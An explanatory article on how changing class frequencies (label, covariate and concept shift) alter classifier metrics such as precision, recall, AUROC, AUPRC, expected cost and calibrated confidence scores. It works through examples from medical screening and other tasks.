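# Prevalence shift and label shift in classifiers: how changing class frequencies affect precision, recall and confidence-based performance estimates

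## Classifiers, confusion matrices and three kinds of data shift

A classifier is a program that sorts cases into classes, such as emails into spam and legitimate, or chest X-rays into those that show pneumonia and those that don't. Developers measure its performance on source data, whose true classes they know, and then use it on target data, whose true classes usually become known late or never. The prevalence of a class, also called the class prior or base rate, is the share of cases that truly belong to it. Prevalence often differs between source and target data. For example, pneumonia is rarer in August than in January, and a test set may contain equal numbers of sick and healthy patients, a balance that almost no clinic sees.

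Any such difference in class frequencies is a prevalence shift. It can drastically change some measures of a classifier's quality and leave others untouched, depending on what else changed along with the class frequencies. In the simplest case, called label shift, only the proportions change, while sick and healthy people each look the same as before.

### Scores, thresholds and the four cells

Most classifiers compute a score before they give an answer. The score commonly lies between 0 and 1, and a higher score marks a case as more likely to belong to the positive class (the one people are looking for, such as spam or disease). The classifier then flags every case whose score reaches a threshold. A lower threshold catches more of the positives but raises more false alarms, so one score can give many different yes/no classifiers, depending on the threshold.

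Setting the flags against the true classes gives four kinds of outcome, and the table that counts them is the confusion matrix. Consider a classifier that flags 90% of the positives and leaves 95% of the negatives unflagged. Its developers validated it on source data in which half the cases were positive. As fractions of all cases, its confusion matrix is:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
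| Truly positive | 0.45 (true positives) | 0.05 (false negatives) | 0.50 |
| Truly negative | 0.025 (false positives) | 0.475 (true negatives) | 0.50 |
| Total | 0.475 | 0.525 | 1 |

Sensitivity, usually called recall in machine learning, is the share of positives the classifier flags, here 0.45 / 0.50 = 0.90. Specificity is the share of negatives it leaves unflagged, 0.475 / 0.50 = 0.95. Each uses a single row, so neither depends on the row's size. Precision, or positive predictive value, is the share of flagged cases that are truly positive. It uses a column, 0.45 / 0.475, which is about 0.947. Negative predictive value is the share of unflagged cases that are truly negative, 0.475 / 0.525, or about 0.905. A column combines cases from both rows, so these two measures depend on the rows' relative sizes. Accuracy, the share of all cases the classifier gets right, is 0.45 + 0.475 = 0.925.

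Suppose the same classifier is then used where 1% of cases are positive. The top row of the confusion matrix, which contains the positive cases, shrinks from 50% of all cases to 1%. The proportions within each row may or may not stay the same. To judge how far to trust a flag on a patient, a doctor needs to know both the new share of positive cases and whether those proportions have changed.

A classifier is calibrated when its scores can be read as probabilities, so that 80% of the cases scored 0.8 are truly positive. Kivimäki, Białek and colleagues (2025), in *Performance Estimation in Binary Classification Using Calibrated Confidence*, write this as P(Y = 1 | S = s) = s for every score s, where S is the score and Y is 1 for positive cases. The flag in the example becomes a calibrated score on its source data if it reports 0.947 for flagged cases and 0.095 for the others. A calibrated classifier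 can still be inaccurate. Moreo (2025) points out in *On the Interconnections of Calibration, Quantification, and Classifier Accuracy Prediction* that with a calibrated score of 0.60, a "yes" will still be wrong four times in ten. A classifier that gave 0.5 to every case in a balanced data set would be perfectly calibrated but useless. Calibration is also defined for a particular distribution of data, so scores that are calibrated on the source can be badly off on the target.

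### What changes and what stays fixed

Write X for the features of a case, meaning everything the classifier receives about it, and Y for its true class. The joint distribution P(X, Y) gives the frequency of each combination of features and class. Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012), in *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*, a survey that tried to settle the field's vocabulary, recommend the term dataset shift for any difference between the joint distribution in training and the one in use. Every joint distribution splits into two factors, and it does so in two ways (the vertical bar means "given"):

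P(X, Y) = P(Y | X) P(X)

P(X, Y) = P(X | Y) P(Y)

If the flag were the only feature, the first formula would give the 0.45 in the top left cell as precision times the flagged share, 0.947 × 0.475. The second would give it as sensitivity times prevalence, 0.90 × 0.50. Both formulas always hold. They matter because a change in the world may alter one factor and not the other, and the three standard kinds of shift differ in which factor stays the same.

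| Shift | What changes | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Label shift | the class frequencies, P(Y) | the distribution of features within each class |
| Covariate shift | the distribution of features, P(X) | the probability of each class given the features |
| Concept shift | the probability of each class given the features | the distribution of features, P(X) |

An epidemic is the usual illustration of label shift. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, imagine a pneumonia model that its developers train in August, when 0.1% of patients have the disease. In January the model suddenly flags 5%. The lungs of pneumonia patients look on an X-ray just as they did in summer, and there are simply more such patients. The features within each class stay put, and so does anything computed from them. A classifier's output depends on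 the class only through the features, so its class-conditional behaviour, the way its outputs are distributed within each true class, is also the same as before. Under label shift the classifier of the example would keep its 0.90 and its 0.95. (The reverse does not follow: both figures could also survive a change in the features that the classifier happens to ignore.)

Amos Storkey's opening chapter in *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning* (2009), edited by Quiñonero-Candela, Sugiyama and colleagues, illustrates covariate shift with a model that estimates a person's risk of lung cancer in the next five years from recent smoking habits. If the model is used on a population with different habits, or a public smoking ban changes habits in the original population, the mix of inputs changes but the risk associated with a given habit stays the same.

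Concept shift occurs when the same case would be labelled differently in different datasets. *Causality matters in medical imaging* (Castro, Walker and Glocker, 2019) gives the example of an international project in which health centres use slightly different grading scales, or some employ trainees and others senior radiologists. If one centre counts borderline findings as disease, its measured prevalence will be higher even if its patients are no different. Castro and colleagues see no clear remedy other than relabelling some of the data.

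The last row of the table fixes P(X) because a change in P(Y | X) alone does not distinguish concept shift from label shift, since label shift changes P(Y | X) too. For example, Lipton and colleagues observe that a cough is much stronger evidence of pneumonia during an epidemic than at other times. Under label shift, Bayes' rule gives the new P(Y | X) once the new prevalence is known, but no such formula applies when the definition of a class changes. *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) puts label and covariate shift among the problems that reweighting can partly repair, and treats concept shift as the one where standard adaptation methods lose their guarantee.

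### Why a new prevalence does not establish label shift

Prevalence can change under any of the three kinds of shift. The overview table in *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) does not specify whether class frequencies change under covariate shift. Invented figures for the smoking case show that different shifts can produce the same fall in prevalence. Suppose that 10% of smokers and 1% of non-smokers develop lung cancer within five years, that half of the source population smokes, and that a crude classifier flags every smoker. Prevalence in the source is then 5.5%. It could fall to 2.8% in at least two ways. Smoking could decline until only a fifth of the population smokes, which is a covariate shift. Or smoking habits could stay the same while whoever assembles the target data drops about half of the cancer patients at random, which is a label shift.

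| | Source | Fewer smokers (covariate shift) | Fewer cancer patients kept (label shift) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | 5.5% | 2.8% | 2.8% |
| Sensitivity | 91% | 71% | 91% |
| Specificity | 52% | 81% | 52% |
| Precision | 10% | 10% | 5.2% |

The two targets have the same prevalence but otherwise differ. An analyst who assumed label shift in the first would predict half the true precision and overstate sensitivity by 20 percentage points. Unlabelled target data do not generally show which assumption is right, since several may fit the same observations, as *A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation* notes.

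Precision stayed the same in the middle column only because the flag contained all the information in the features. When a flag leaves some of that information out, precision can change. Suppose the features also recorded how much each person smokes, but the classifier still flagged all smokers alike. If heavy smokers became rarer among the flagged, precision would fall even though no individual's risk had changed. For this reason *Calibrate-Extrapolate* (2024), a framework for estimating prevalence with classifiers, lists a stable calibration curve, meaning a fixed relation between score and probability, as an assumption in addition to covariate shift. Label shift needs no extra assumption, because if the distribution of features within each class is fixed, so is the distribution of any score computed from them.

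### Which way the causes run

If we cannot identify the shift from the numbers alone, knowing how the data arose may help. The standard argument comes from *On Causal and Anticausal Learning* (Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues, 2012), which assumes that the mechanism that turns a cause into its effect is independent of how often each cause occurs. If one changes, there is no reason to expect the other to change with it.

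In some tasks the class produces the features. The intention to write a 7 produces the marks on the paper, and a disease produces symptoms. The mechanism is then P(X | Y), which should stay the same when P(Y) changes. This is label shift, and predicting the class in such a task means reasoning from effect to cause, which Schölkopf and colleagues call anticausal prediction. Where the features produce the class, as smoking produces cancer, the mechanism is P(Y | X) and covariate shift is the natural expectation. Volpi, Moreo and Sebastiani (2025) show in *LEAP* that the same disease can fit either case, because a model can predict it from causes such as age, smoking and cholesterol or from effects such as nausea and abdominal pain.

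The causal direction also depends on where the labels came from. Castro and colleagues propose asking whether the label would have been different if someone had digitally edited the image beforehand. Editing a photograph of a skin lesion would not change a biopsy result, because the pathology laboratory never used the photograph. The cancer caused both the lesion's appearance and the result. If the label is instead a dermatologist's verdict of "benign", "suspicious" or "malignant" based on the photograph, editing the photograph could change it, so the image causes the label. Labels from radiology reports are harder to classify, since the radiologist may have relied on blood tests as well as on the scan.

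I would not lean on this argument for more than a first guess.

The way a class produces its features can also change. Castro and colleagues call it manifestation shift when a disease shows itself differently in the anatomy of the new population. Prevalence may rise at the same time, but the label shift assumption still fails, even though the class causes the features. Authors also disagree about how to classify particular tasks. Kivimäki and colleagues treat predicting disease from symptoms as typical of covariate shift, for instance when developers train a model on an unrepresentative group and apply it to everyone, and they reserve label shift for epidemics. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) ties covariate shift to features that cause the class, yet its example is a model trained to recognise cats and dogs in photographs and then applied to cartoons. Lipton and colleagues'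 reading implies that the animal causes the picture, but the label shift assumption fails there anyway because cartoon cats do not look like photographed ones.

Label shift and covariate shift can both hold at once. If every picture unmistakably showed either a cat or a dog, changing only the proportion of cats would leave both conditional distributions unchanged. Neither assumption may hold when both kinds of change happen in sequence, as when an epidemic raises the share of sick people and the hospital then begins to admit only older patients. *Factorizable joint shift revisited* (Tasche, 2026) analyses this combination. For each pair of features x and class y, the ratio of target frequency to source frequency is the product of one term that depends only on x and another that depends only on y. The shift is a label shift if the first term is constant and a covariate shift if the second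 is. Tasche cites criticism that either assumption alone is too narrow for common tasks.

### One name, several meanings

Label shift is also called prior probability shift, target shift and class-prior change, and covariate shift is also called population drift. These synonyms do little harm, but researchers also use the same name for different things, which Moreno-Torres and colleagues criticized in 2012. One definition of covariate shift they collected has P(Y | X) changing, although the term usually means that P(Y | X) stays fixed. They restrict covariate shift to tasks where the features cause the class, and label shift to tasks where the class causes the features, while Tasche defines both only by which distribution stays fixed. Castro and colleagues use "prevalence shift" to mean only label shift.

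Two recent publications define label shift in ways that describe other kinds of shift. *The Distribution Shift Problem in Transportation Networks using Reinforcement Learning and AI* (2025) defines it as a change in P(Y) with P(Y | X) unchanged. But P(X) and P(Y | X) together determine P(Y), so P(X) must have changed too, which makes this covariate shift. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026), an introduction to the subject, defines it as a change in the label distribution with the feature distribution unchanged. P(Y | X) must then have changed, which makes this concept shift. Sensitivity and specificity provably stay the same under the usual definition of label shift, but they can change under either of these. Moreo found the opposite mistake in work on calibration, which described a setting as covariate shift although the model was trained on nearly balanced classes and applied to very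 unequal ones.

The example classifier went from data with 50% positives to data with 1%, which could have happened in several ways. Its developers may have drawn equal numbers of positives and negatives at random from the population where it is now used. This balancing is common when one class is rare, and it produces label shift by construction, whether the class causes the features or the features cause the class. But they may instead have taken the positives from a hospital ward and the negatives from healthy volunteers. The target population then includes people with other illnesses, some of whom resemble the positives far more closely than any volunteer did, and there is no reason to expect the specificity of 0.95 to hold for them.

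## What theory says about precision, recall and other scores when class frequencies change

If the developers of the example classifier balanced their source data by random sampling, its sensitivity of 0.90 and specificity of 0.95 carry over to the target data. These two figures and the new prevalence determine every cell of the new confusion matrix, and therefore every measure computed from it.

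### The odds that a flag is right

Among 10,000 target cases, 100 are positive, and the classifier flags 90 of them. It also flags 5% of the 9,900 negatives, or 495 false positives. Precision is therefore 90 / 585, or 0.154, compared with 0.947 on the source data.

The general formula is Bayes' theorem, which Grunau and Linn (2018), in *Detection and Diagnostic Overall Accuracy Measures of Medical Tests*, apply to clinical tests. With π for the prevalence:

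precision = sensitivity × π / [sensitivity × π + (1 − specificity) × (1 − π)]

The numerator is the share of all cases that are both positive and flagged, and the denominator adds the negatives that the classifier flags by mistake. Dividing the probability that a flag is right by the probability that it is wrong cancels the denominator and leaves a simpler relation:

precision / (1 − precision) = [sensitivity / (1 − specificity)] × [π / (1 − π)]

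The left side is the odds that a flag is right. The last factor is the prior odds, the odds that a case is positive before the classifier is run. The factor between them is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more often the classifier flags a positive than a negative. Here it is 0.90 / 0.05 = 18, and under label shift it stays the same at any prevalence. At 50% prevalence the prior odds are 1, so the odds that a flag is right are 18 to 1. At 1% the prior odds are 1 to 99, so the odds that a flag is right are 18 to 99, a precision of 0.154. A flag is equally strong evidence in both cases, but at 1% prevalence the starting probability is much lower, so a flag raises the probability of disease only to about 15%. Half the flags are right when the prior odds are 1 to 18, a prevalence of about 5.3%.

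The odds form also converts precision at one prevalence into precision at another, even when the sensitivity and specificity are unpublished. *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (Jaspers, Caetano and colleagues, 2026) reports on a competition in which 11 teams built software to spot early cancerous change in images of Barrett's oesophagus, a condition of the gullet that raises the risk of cancer. The test set held 3,232 images with such change and 23,176 without. At a threshold that caught 90% of the positives, the winning system had a precision of 0.320. The organisers then resampled the positives to one per 100 normal images, the ratio they expect in routine surveillance, and precision fell to 0.035. The odds form predicts 0.033 from the first precision and the two class ratios. Because the organisers resampled at random, this result confirms the arithmetic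 but does not show whether precision would change the same way in real clinics.

### The example at four prevalences

| Measure | 50% | 10% | 1% | 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity (recall) | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Specificity | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.925 | 0.925 | 0.925 | 0.925 |
| Precision | 0.947 | 0.667 | 0.154 | 0.018 |
| Negative predictive value | 0.905 | 0.988 | 0.9989 | 0.9999 |
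| Accuracy | 0.925 | 0.945 | 0.9495 | 0.94995 |
| F1 | 0.923 | 0.766 | 0.263 | 0.035 |
| Matthews correlation | 0.851 | 0.746 | 0.360 | 0.122 |

Balanced accuracy is the average of sensitivity and specificity, so prevalence does not affect it. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), and falls as positives become rarer because precision falls. The Matthews correlation coefficient is the correlation between the classifier's flags and the true classes. With π for prevalence and q for the share of cases that the classifier flags, it equals (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × √[π(1 − π) / (q(1 − q))]. The first factor does not change with prevalence, but the second shrinks once positives are so rare that false alarms make up most of the flagged cases.

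Accuracy rises from 0.925 to 0.9495 while precision falls from 0.947 to 0.154. Grunau and Linn explain this by writing accuracy as a weighted average, sensitivity × π + specificity × (1 − π). As positives become rarer, specificity gets more weight, and in the example it is higher than sensitivity. They illustrate this with published data on the exercise electrocardiogram as a test for coronary disease, with a sensitivity of 0.60 and a specificity of 0.91. Its accuracy is 0.63 when 90% of patients have the disease and 0.89 when 5% do. At 1% prevalence, a classifier that never flagged anyone would have an accuracy of 0.99, higher than the 0.9495 in the first example.

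Accuracy does not change with prevalence when sensitivity and specificity are equal, because the weighted average of two equal numbers is the same whatever the weights. This is why a table in Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015), *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, shows an accuracy of 0.6 on both a balanced and an unbalanced data set. The paper's invented classifier has a sensitivity and a specificity of 0.6, so the table does not show that accuracy is unaffected by prevalence in general.

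### Why specificity needs so many decimals

When positives are rare, precision depends far more on the false positive rate (1 − specificity) than on sensitivity. At a prevalence of 0.1% and a sensitivity of 0.90, a specificity of 0.999 gives a precision of 0.47, and a specificity of 0.9995 gives 0.64. Most validation reports would round both specificities to 1.00. With specificity at 0.999, a drop in sensitivity from 0.90 to 0.80 lowers precision only from 0.47 to 0.44.

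An ordinary test set cannot measure specificity this finely. Among 1,000 negatives, a classifier with specificity 0.999 produces one false alarm on average, and one with 0.9995 produces 0.5. Even a test with no false alarms would be weak evidence, since a classifier with specificity 0.997 achieves that about one time in twenty, and its precision at 0.1% prevalence would be 0.23. Distinguishing 0.999 from 0.9995 with confidence takes tens of thousands of negatives, and they have to resemble the negatives in the target population, so healthy volunteers would not be suitable.

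### In what sense recall stays fixed

Under label shift, a classifier's recall stays the same if its scoring function and threshold do. In practice, people often change either one when they move a classifier to a new setting, which changes its recall.

Some classifiers use a lower threshold to catch more positives. *An open-source, configurable machine learning pipeline for predicting blood culture outcomes* (McFadden, Inglis and Reynolds, 2026) describes software that flags patients likely to have a bloodstream infection. By default, it flags at a probability of 0.3 instead of the usual 0.5, because clinicians fear missing an infection more than any other error.

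Other operators need a minimum precision, and at low prevalence meeting it can greatly reduce recall. Suppose the scores in each class follow bell curves of equal width, and one threshold gives the example's recall of 0.90 and specificity of 0.95. At 1% prevalence, an operator who wants half the flags to be right must raise the threshold until the likelihood ratio (recall divided by the false positive rate) reaches 99, and recall drops to 0.68. Keeping the source precision of 0.947 would require a likelihood ratio of nearly 1,800, and recall would be below 0.24. Correcting the scores for a lower prevalence has a similar effect to raising the threshold if the operator still flags at 0.5, because the correction lowers every score.

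Measured recall can also change by chance when true recall has not. A random sample of 1,000 target cases at 1% prevalence contains about ten positives. If it contains exactly ten and true recall is 0.90, the classifier will catch all ten about 35% of the time and seven or fewer about 7% of the time. In the Barrett's competition, the public training data held only 158 positive images, and one team found that precision at 90% recall varied so much between validation splits that it was hard to estimate reliably.

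### The argument over ROC and precision-recall curves

Every measure in the table is computed at a single threshold. To evaluate a score across all thresholds, researchers plot a curve and often summarise it by the area underneath. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots sensitivity against the false positive rate. Its area, AUROC, equals the probability that a randomly chosen positive scores higher than a randomly chosen negative. Each axis is computed within one class, so label shift does not change the curve. The precision-recall curve plots precision against recall, and its area, AUPRC, changes with prevalence. A classifier that guesses at random has an AUPRC equal to the prevalence, while its AUROC is always 0.5.

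Saito and Rehmsmeier argue for precision-recall curves when positives are rare. They say readers draw wrong conclusions from a good specificity, whereas precision directly measures the fraction of flagged cases that are real. The bell-curve version of the example supports their argument. Its AUROC is 0.98 at any prevalence, yet at 1% prevalence five flags in six are false. The winner in the Barrett's competition had an AUROC of 0.92 and, at the realistic ratio, about 28 false alarms for every true find.

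Another reason to distrust the area under the whole ROC curve (AUROC), and probably the best one, is that it can barely change when precision improves substantially. Halving the false positive rate from 0.001 to 0.0005 raises precision at 0.1% prevalence from 0.47 to 0.64, but shifting an entire ROC curve left by 0.0005 adds at most 0.0005 to its area. Imani, Joudaki and colleagues (2026), in *Why ROC-AUC Is Misleading for Highly Imbalanced Data*, found this kind of compression in practice. They compared 20 combinations of classifier and resampling method on each of three data sets (card fraud, yeast proteins and ozone levels) with between 0.17% and 2.9% positives. AUROC was high even for poor performers, while the Matthews correlation and F2, a version of F1 that gives recall more weight, ranked the combinations most consistently. They recommend those two as the main measures, with AUPRC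 as a supplement. Ventura, Andrade and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Area Under the Receiver Operating Characteristic Curve*, also conclude from clinical data that AUROC alone is insufficient, and recommend reporting F1 averaged over the classes along with results for each class.

By Imani and colleagues' own formula, AUROC compares only positives with negatives, so its high values can't come from comparisons between pairs of negatives, as they claim. Rarity by itself doesn't push the area towards 1 either, although they write that nearly any working classifier reaches 0.90 to 0.99 under severe imbalance. Richardson, Trevizani and colleagues (2024) had already tested this in *The receiver operating characteristic curve accurately assesses imbalanced datasets*. They drew scores for three simulated classifiers of differing quality from fixed bell curves, 1,000 times each at ratios of one positive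 to 1, 9 and 99 negatives. AUROC did not change with the ratio, and for the weakest classifier the bell curves imply an area of only about 0.64. AUPRC changed drastically. Subtracting the prevalence, dividing by it and rescaling all failed to remove the effect, because its size depends on the classifier. An AUPRC of 0.6 on one data set and 0.4 on another therefore doesn't show which classifier is better.

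Their result depends on the distribution of scores within each class staying fixed. They tested this with a real model that predicts which parts of an antibody bind to their target. When they added negatives at random, AUROC held steady and AUPRC fell. When they added only negatives with the lowest score, AUROC rose and AUPRC stayed the same. Neither measure is therefore stable under every change in class frequencies. The running example behaves in the same way if 9,000 negatives that the classifier never flags are added to 1,000 cases at 10% prevalence. Prevalence drops to 1%, but the flagged cases don't change, so precision stays at 0.667 while specificity rises from 0.95 to 0.995. Anyone who assumed label shift would predict a precision of 0.154.

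When two classifiers face the same data, differences in prevalence drop out, and the question is which mistakes a summary should weigh most. McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, answer it with a theorem. Let t be the score of a randomly drawn positive, FPR(t) the false positive rate at that threshold, and q(t) the share of all cases that score above it. Then, averaging over the positives:

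AUROC = 1 − average of FPR(t)

AUPRC = 1 − (1 − π) × average of [FPR(t) / q(t)]

Dividing by q(t) gives more weight to false positives near the top of the ranking, where few cases score higher. Suppose a single positive is ranked among 99 negatives. Moving it from second place to first doubles its precision from 1/2 to 1, while moving it from last place to second last raises its precision from 1/100 to 1/99. AUROC gains 1/99 either way. McDermott and colleagues conclude that the choice between the two scores should depend on how the classifier will be used and little on how rare the positives are. AUPRC suits a laboratory that can test only its most promising molecules, because it cares about the top of the list. For early cancer screening, McDermott and colleagues recommend AUROC, because doctors miss the positives at the bottom of the list.

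They also report that choosing by AUPRC can unfairly favor groups with higher prevalence. In a simulation with one group at 5% prevalence and another at 1%, repeatedly choosing the candidate ranking with the highest AUPRC improved results for the first group and eventually worsened them for the second, while choosing by AUROC improved both. The evidence from four real data sets was weaker. Results were mixed where the groups differed little in prevalence, and the effect became clearer as the gap widened. McDermott and colleagues also searched 1.5 million papers and found 424 stating that AUPRC is better for unbalanced data. Of these, 167 gave no citation, and more than half of the rest cited only papers that do not make the claim.

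I find the case against AUPRC as a default persuasive, at least for comparing classifiers before anyone knows where they will be used. But that doesn't make AUROC a good guide to deployment. For people who care only about the top of the ranking, Richardson and colleagues offer a compromise, a partial AUROC that stops at a chosen false positive rate, often 0.1. Its value doesn't change under label shift. In their antibody example, the better model beat a simple baseline by 0.07 on this measure and by 0.02 on the full AUROC. The usual cut-off of 0.1 is high, though, because at 1% prevalence it allows about ten false positives for every positive in the data.

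Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, object to any such cut-off, and equally to demands like "at least 90% sensitivity". Such a demand can imply very different thresholds depending on specificity and prevalence, and it does not account for the harm of a false alarm. The objection applies to the Barrett's competition, whose main measure was precision at 90% recall. The competition's ranking also depended on the measure. Across 1,000 resampled test sets, one team most often came first on both precision at 90% recall and AUROC, but a different team most often came first on AUPRC.

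### Expected cost

Van Calster and colleagues would keep AUROC for judging how well a score separates the classes, and judge its usefulness separately by what the errors cost. Godau, Kalinowski and colleagues (2023), in *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts*, propose a measure of that kind for classifiers that move between populations. Expected cost is the sum, over every true class k and every predicted class j, of

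π(k) × R(k, j) × c(k, j)

where π(k) is the prevalence of class k, R(k, j) is the share of class k that the classifier assigns to class j, and c(k, j) is the cost of doing so. The source data supply R, and the prevalences are those of the target. With two classes, and no cost for correct answers, the formula becomes

expected cost = π × (1 − sensitivity) × cost of a miss + (1 − π) × (1 − specificity) × cost of a false alarm

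If every error costs 1, this is simply 1 minus the accuracy at the target prevalence. The measure becomes more useful when the costs differ. Van Calster and colleagues discuss a model that estimates the risk that an ovarian tumour is malignant, for which doctors often recommend advanced surgery at a risk of 10% or more. That threshold implies that a missed cancer is nine times as bad as an unnecessary operation. With the same 9-to-1 ratio, and a false alarm as the unit of cost, the example classifier gives:

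| Prevalence | Expected cost per case | Cheapest rule without the classifier |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.475 | 0.500 (flag everyone) |
| 10% | 0.135 | 0.900 (flag everyone or no one) |
| 1% | 0.0585 | 0.0900 (flag no one) |
| 0.1% | 0.0509 | 0.0090 (flag no one) |

Precision falls at every step down this table, but the classifier is most useful at 10% prevalence. At 50%, where precision is 0.947, it barely improves on flagging everyone. It is still worth using at 1%, but at 0.1% its cost is more than five times that of flagging no one. By the odds form, the classifier has a lower cost than flagging no one when the number of false alarms per true positive is smaller than the cost ratio. That number is 5.5 at 1% prevalence and 55.5 at 0.1%.

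Net benefit, the measure that Van Calster and colleagues recommend, is the share of all cases that are true positives minus the share that are false positives, with each false positive weighted by t / (1 − t) for a decision threshold t. With t at 10%, the weight is 1/9, and the example's net benefit at 1% prevalence is 0.009 − 0.0495/9 = 0.0035. At a given prevalence, net benefit ranks classifiers exactly as expected cost does if the error costs match this weight. *An Imbalance-Robust Evaluation Framework for Extreme Risk Forecasts* (2025) takes a related approach to very rare events. It uses a fixed parameter for an institution's relative tolerance of the two types of error, while the threshold adapts to the data.

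The choice of threshold also depends on the costs of errors. If scores are calibrated for the target population, expected cost is lowest when a case is flagged if its score is at least the cost of a false alarm divided by the combined cost of a false alarm and a missed case. This threshold is 0.1 when a missed case costs nine times as much as a false alarm. A threshold tuned on source data to maximise F1 or the Matthews correlation has no such justification, and Godau and colleagues found that tuned thresholds did not carry over to other prevalences. Van Calster and colleagues criticise F1 and accuracy at cost-based thresholds because a model can score better by being wrong. For example, if a patient's true risk is 20% and the threshold is 10%, a correct model flags the patient, although the flag will be a false alarm four times in five. A model that wrongly estimates the risk at 5% does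 not flag the patient and has higher expected accuracy.

The weakness of expected cost is that somebody has to supply the costs. Before a classifier has a definite use, there may be no sensible figures, which is a fair reason to report AUROC at that stage, and later there may be several. Clinicians from different countries put the threshold for the ovarian model anywhere from 5% to 40%, which means treating a miss as 19 times as bad as a false alarm or only 1.5 times as bad. For the example classifier at 1% prevalence, the break-even threshold is its precision, 15.4%, so clinicians with a 5% threshold should use it and those with a 40% threshold should not. Khang, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation crisis in artificial intelligence‐driven computational biology*, ask authors to publish both the raw figures and those recomputed for the target prevalence, along with the assumptions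 behind the conversion. Each clinic could then apply its own costs, using the sensitivity, specificity and an assumed prevalence.

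## What theory says about confidence scores and the estimates built on them

The 10% threshold for the ovarian tumour model makes sense only if a score of 0.10 means a 10% risk among the patients doctors are scoring. Under label shift, a score calibrated on the source data no longer has that meaning on the target data, and Bayes' theorem gives the exact size of the error.

### How far each score moves

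The odds form of Bayes' theorem works for a single case as well as for a flag. For a case with features x, at prevalence π:

P(Y = 1 | x) / P(Y = 0 | x) = [P(x | Y = 1) / P(x | Y = 0)] × [π / (1 − π)]

The first factor on the right is the likelihood ratio again, now for the features x instead of a flag, and label shift leaves it alone. Write s for a score that is calibrated on the source data, s′ for the probability it stands for on the target data, and π_S and π_T for the two prevalences. The log-odds of a probability p is log[p / (1 − p)], and in these terms the correction is an addition:

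log-odds(s′) = log-odds(s) + log-odds(π_T) − log-odds(π_S)

Under label shift, a new prevalence changes the log-odds of every case by the same amount, whatever its features. If prevalence falls from 50% to 1%, the change is −log 99, about −4.6. A score of 0.9 means odds of 9 to 1, and dividing by 99 gives odds of 0.091, or a probability of 0.083.

| Score calibrated at 50% prevalence | What it means at 10% | What it means at 1% |
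|---|---|---|
| 0.095 (example, not flagged) | 0.012 | 0.00106 |
| 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| 0.9 | 0.50 | 0.083 |
| 0.947 (example, flagged) | 0.667 | 0.154 |
| 0.99 | 0.917 | 0.50 |
| 0.999 | 0.991 | 0.910 |

The row for flagged cases matches the example classifier's precision at each prevalence, as it should. The correction does not change the order of the cases, so it does not affect AUROC.

With more than two classes, the rule multiplies each class's score by the ratio of its target prevalence to its source prevalence, then rescales the scores to sum to 1. Sipka, Sulc and Matas (2021) derive this form in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Prior-Shift Adaptation*. Alexandari, Kundaje and Shrikumar (2019) trace it in *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation* to a 2002 paper by Saerens and colleagues.

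Prevalence shift can make a confidence threshold too lenient for some predictions and too strict for others. *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets* (Iqbal, Nasim and Saleem, 2026) describes a bank that sorts customer messages automatically and sends a message to a human when the model is less than 90% confident. After a service outage, complaints rise from one message in ten to four in ten. If the other kinds of message keep their relative frequencies, the odds of a complaint rise sixfold. Suppose the model gives a message 0.9 for "lost card" and 0.1 for "complaint". There is now a 40% chance that it is a complaint, but the bank still handles it automatically as a lost card. A message that scores 0.6 for "complaint" now has a 90% chance of being one, so a human checks it unnecessarily.

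The formula also needs the source prevalence, which is the prevalence at which the scores are calibrated. This can differ from the training prevalence, for instance if the developers trained on balanced data and recalibrated on other data. Alexandari and colleagues take the average of the calibrated scores on held-out source data, which equals the share of positives if the scores are unbiased. A model that was not trained on the task, such as a general language model choosing among given options, has no training prevalence. Iqbal and colleagues substitute an "implicit prior", the average of the model's predictions on development data. On a set of customer requests, this came within 0.033 of the true class frequencies, on a scale where 0 means identical and 1 means no overlap. On financial sentiment it was off by 0.17 to 0.38. They point out that a matching average does not show whether individual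 scores are right, so they treat the correction as something to test and do not guarantee that it works.

### Why temperature scaling cannot make this correction

Neural networks often give scores that are too extreme. The usual fix is temperature scaling, which divides every log-odds by a single number T that developers fit on held-out labelled data. A T above 1 pulls all scores towards 0.5.

Dividing log-odds by a positive T cannot change their sign, so a score of 0.5 stays at 0.5 and scores above 0.5 stay above it. But the move from 50% to 1% prevalence requires 0.5 to become 0.01, and the example's flagged score to go from a log-odds of 2.89 to −1.70. Fitting T on labelled target data doesn't help. In the example, the best single multiplier for the log-odds is about 1.18, which lowers the score of unflagged cases from 0.095 to 0.066 but raises that of flagged cases from 0.947 to 0.968,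 when the right value is 0.154. Unflagged cases dominate the fit because there are sixteen times as many of them.

Godau and colleagues solve the problem with affine scaling, which divides the logits by T and adds a constant for each class. They fit T and the constants on labelled source data, weighting each class by the ratio of its target prevalence to its source prevalence. In the example, each positive would get a weight of 0.02 and each negative 1.98, so that the balanced source data represent a population with 1% positives.

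*RCAF for patient-level thyroid ultrasound malignancy prediction under leakage-free evaluation and calibration* (Sherif, Elsayed and Deif, 2026) applies the formula to a model that estimates whether a thyroid nodule is cancerous. Cancer was present in 26.1% of the development patients and 47.8% of the test patients, so the offset is 0.95, and a score of 0.30 becomes 0.53. On the test patients, the offset reduced expected calibration error, the average gap between the score and the observed frequency among cases with similar scores, from 0.0391 with temperature scaling alone to 0.0238. That is still four times the 0.0059 measured on the development patients. Some of the remaining error may come from the smaller test set, which inflates this measure, and some from differences between the two groups other than prevalence. The paper took the new prevalence from the test labels, which a hospital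 using the model would not have.

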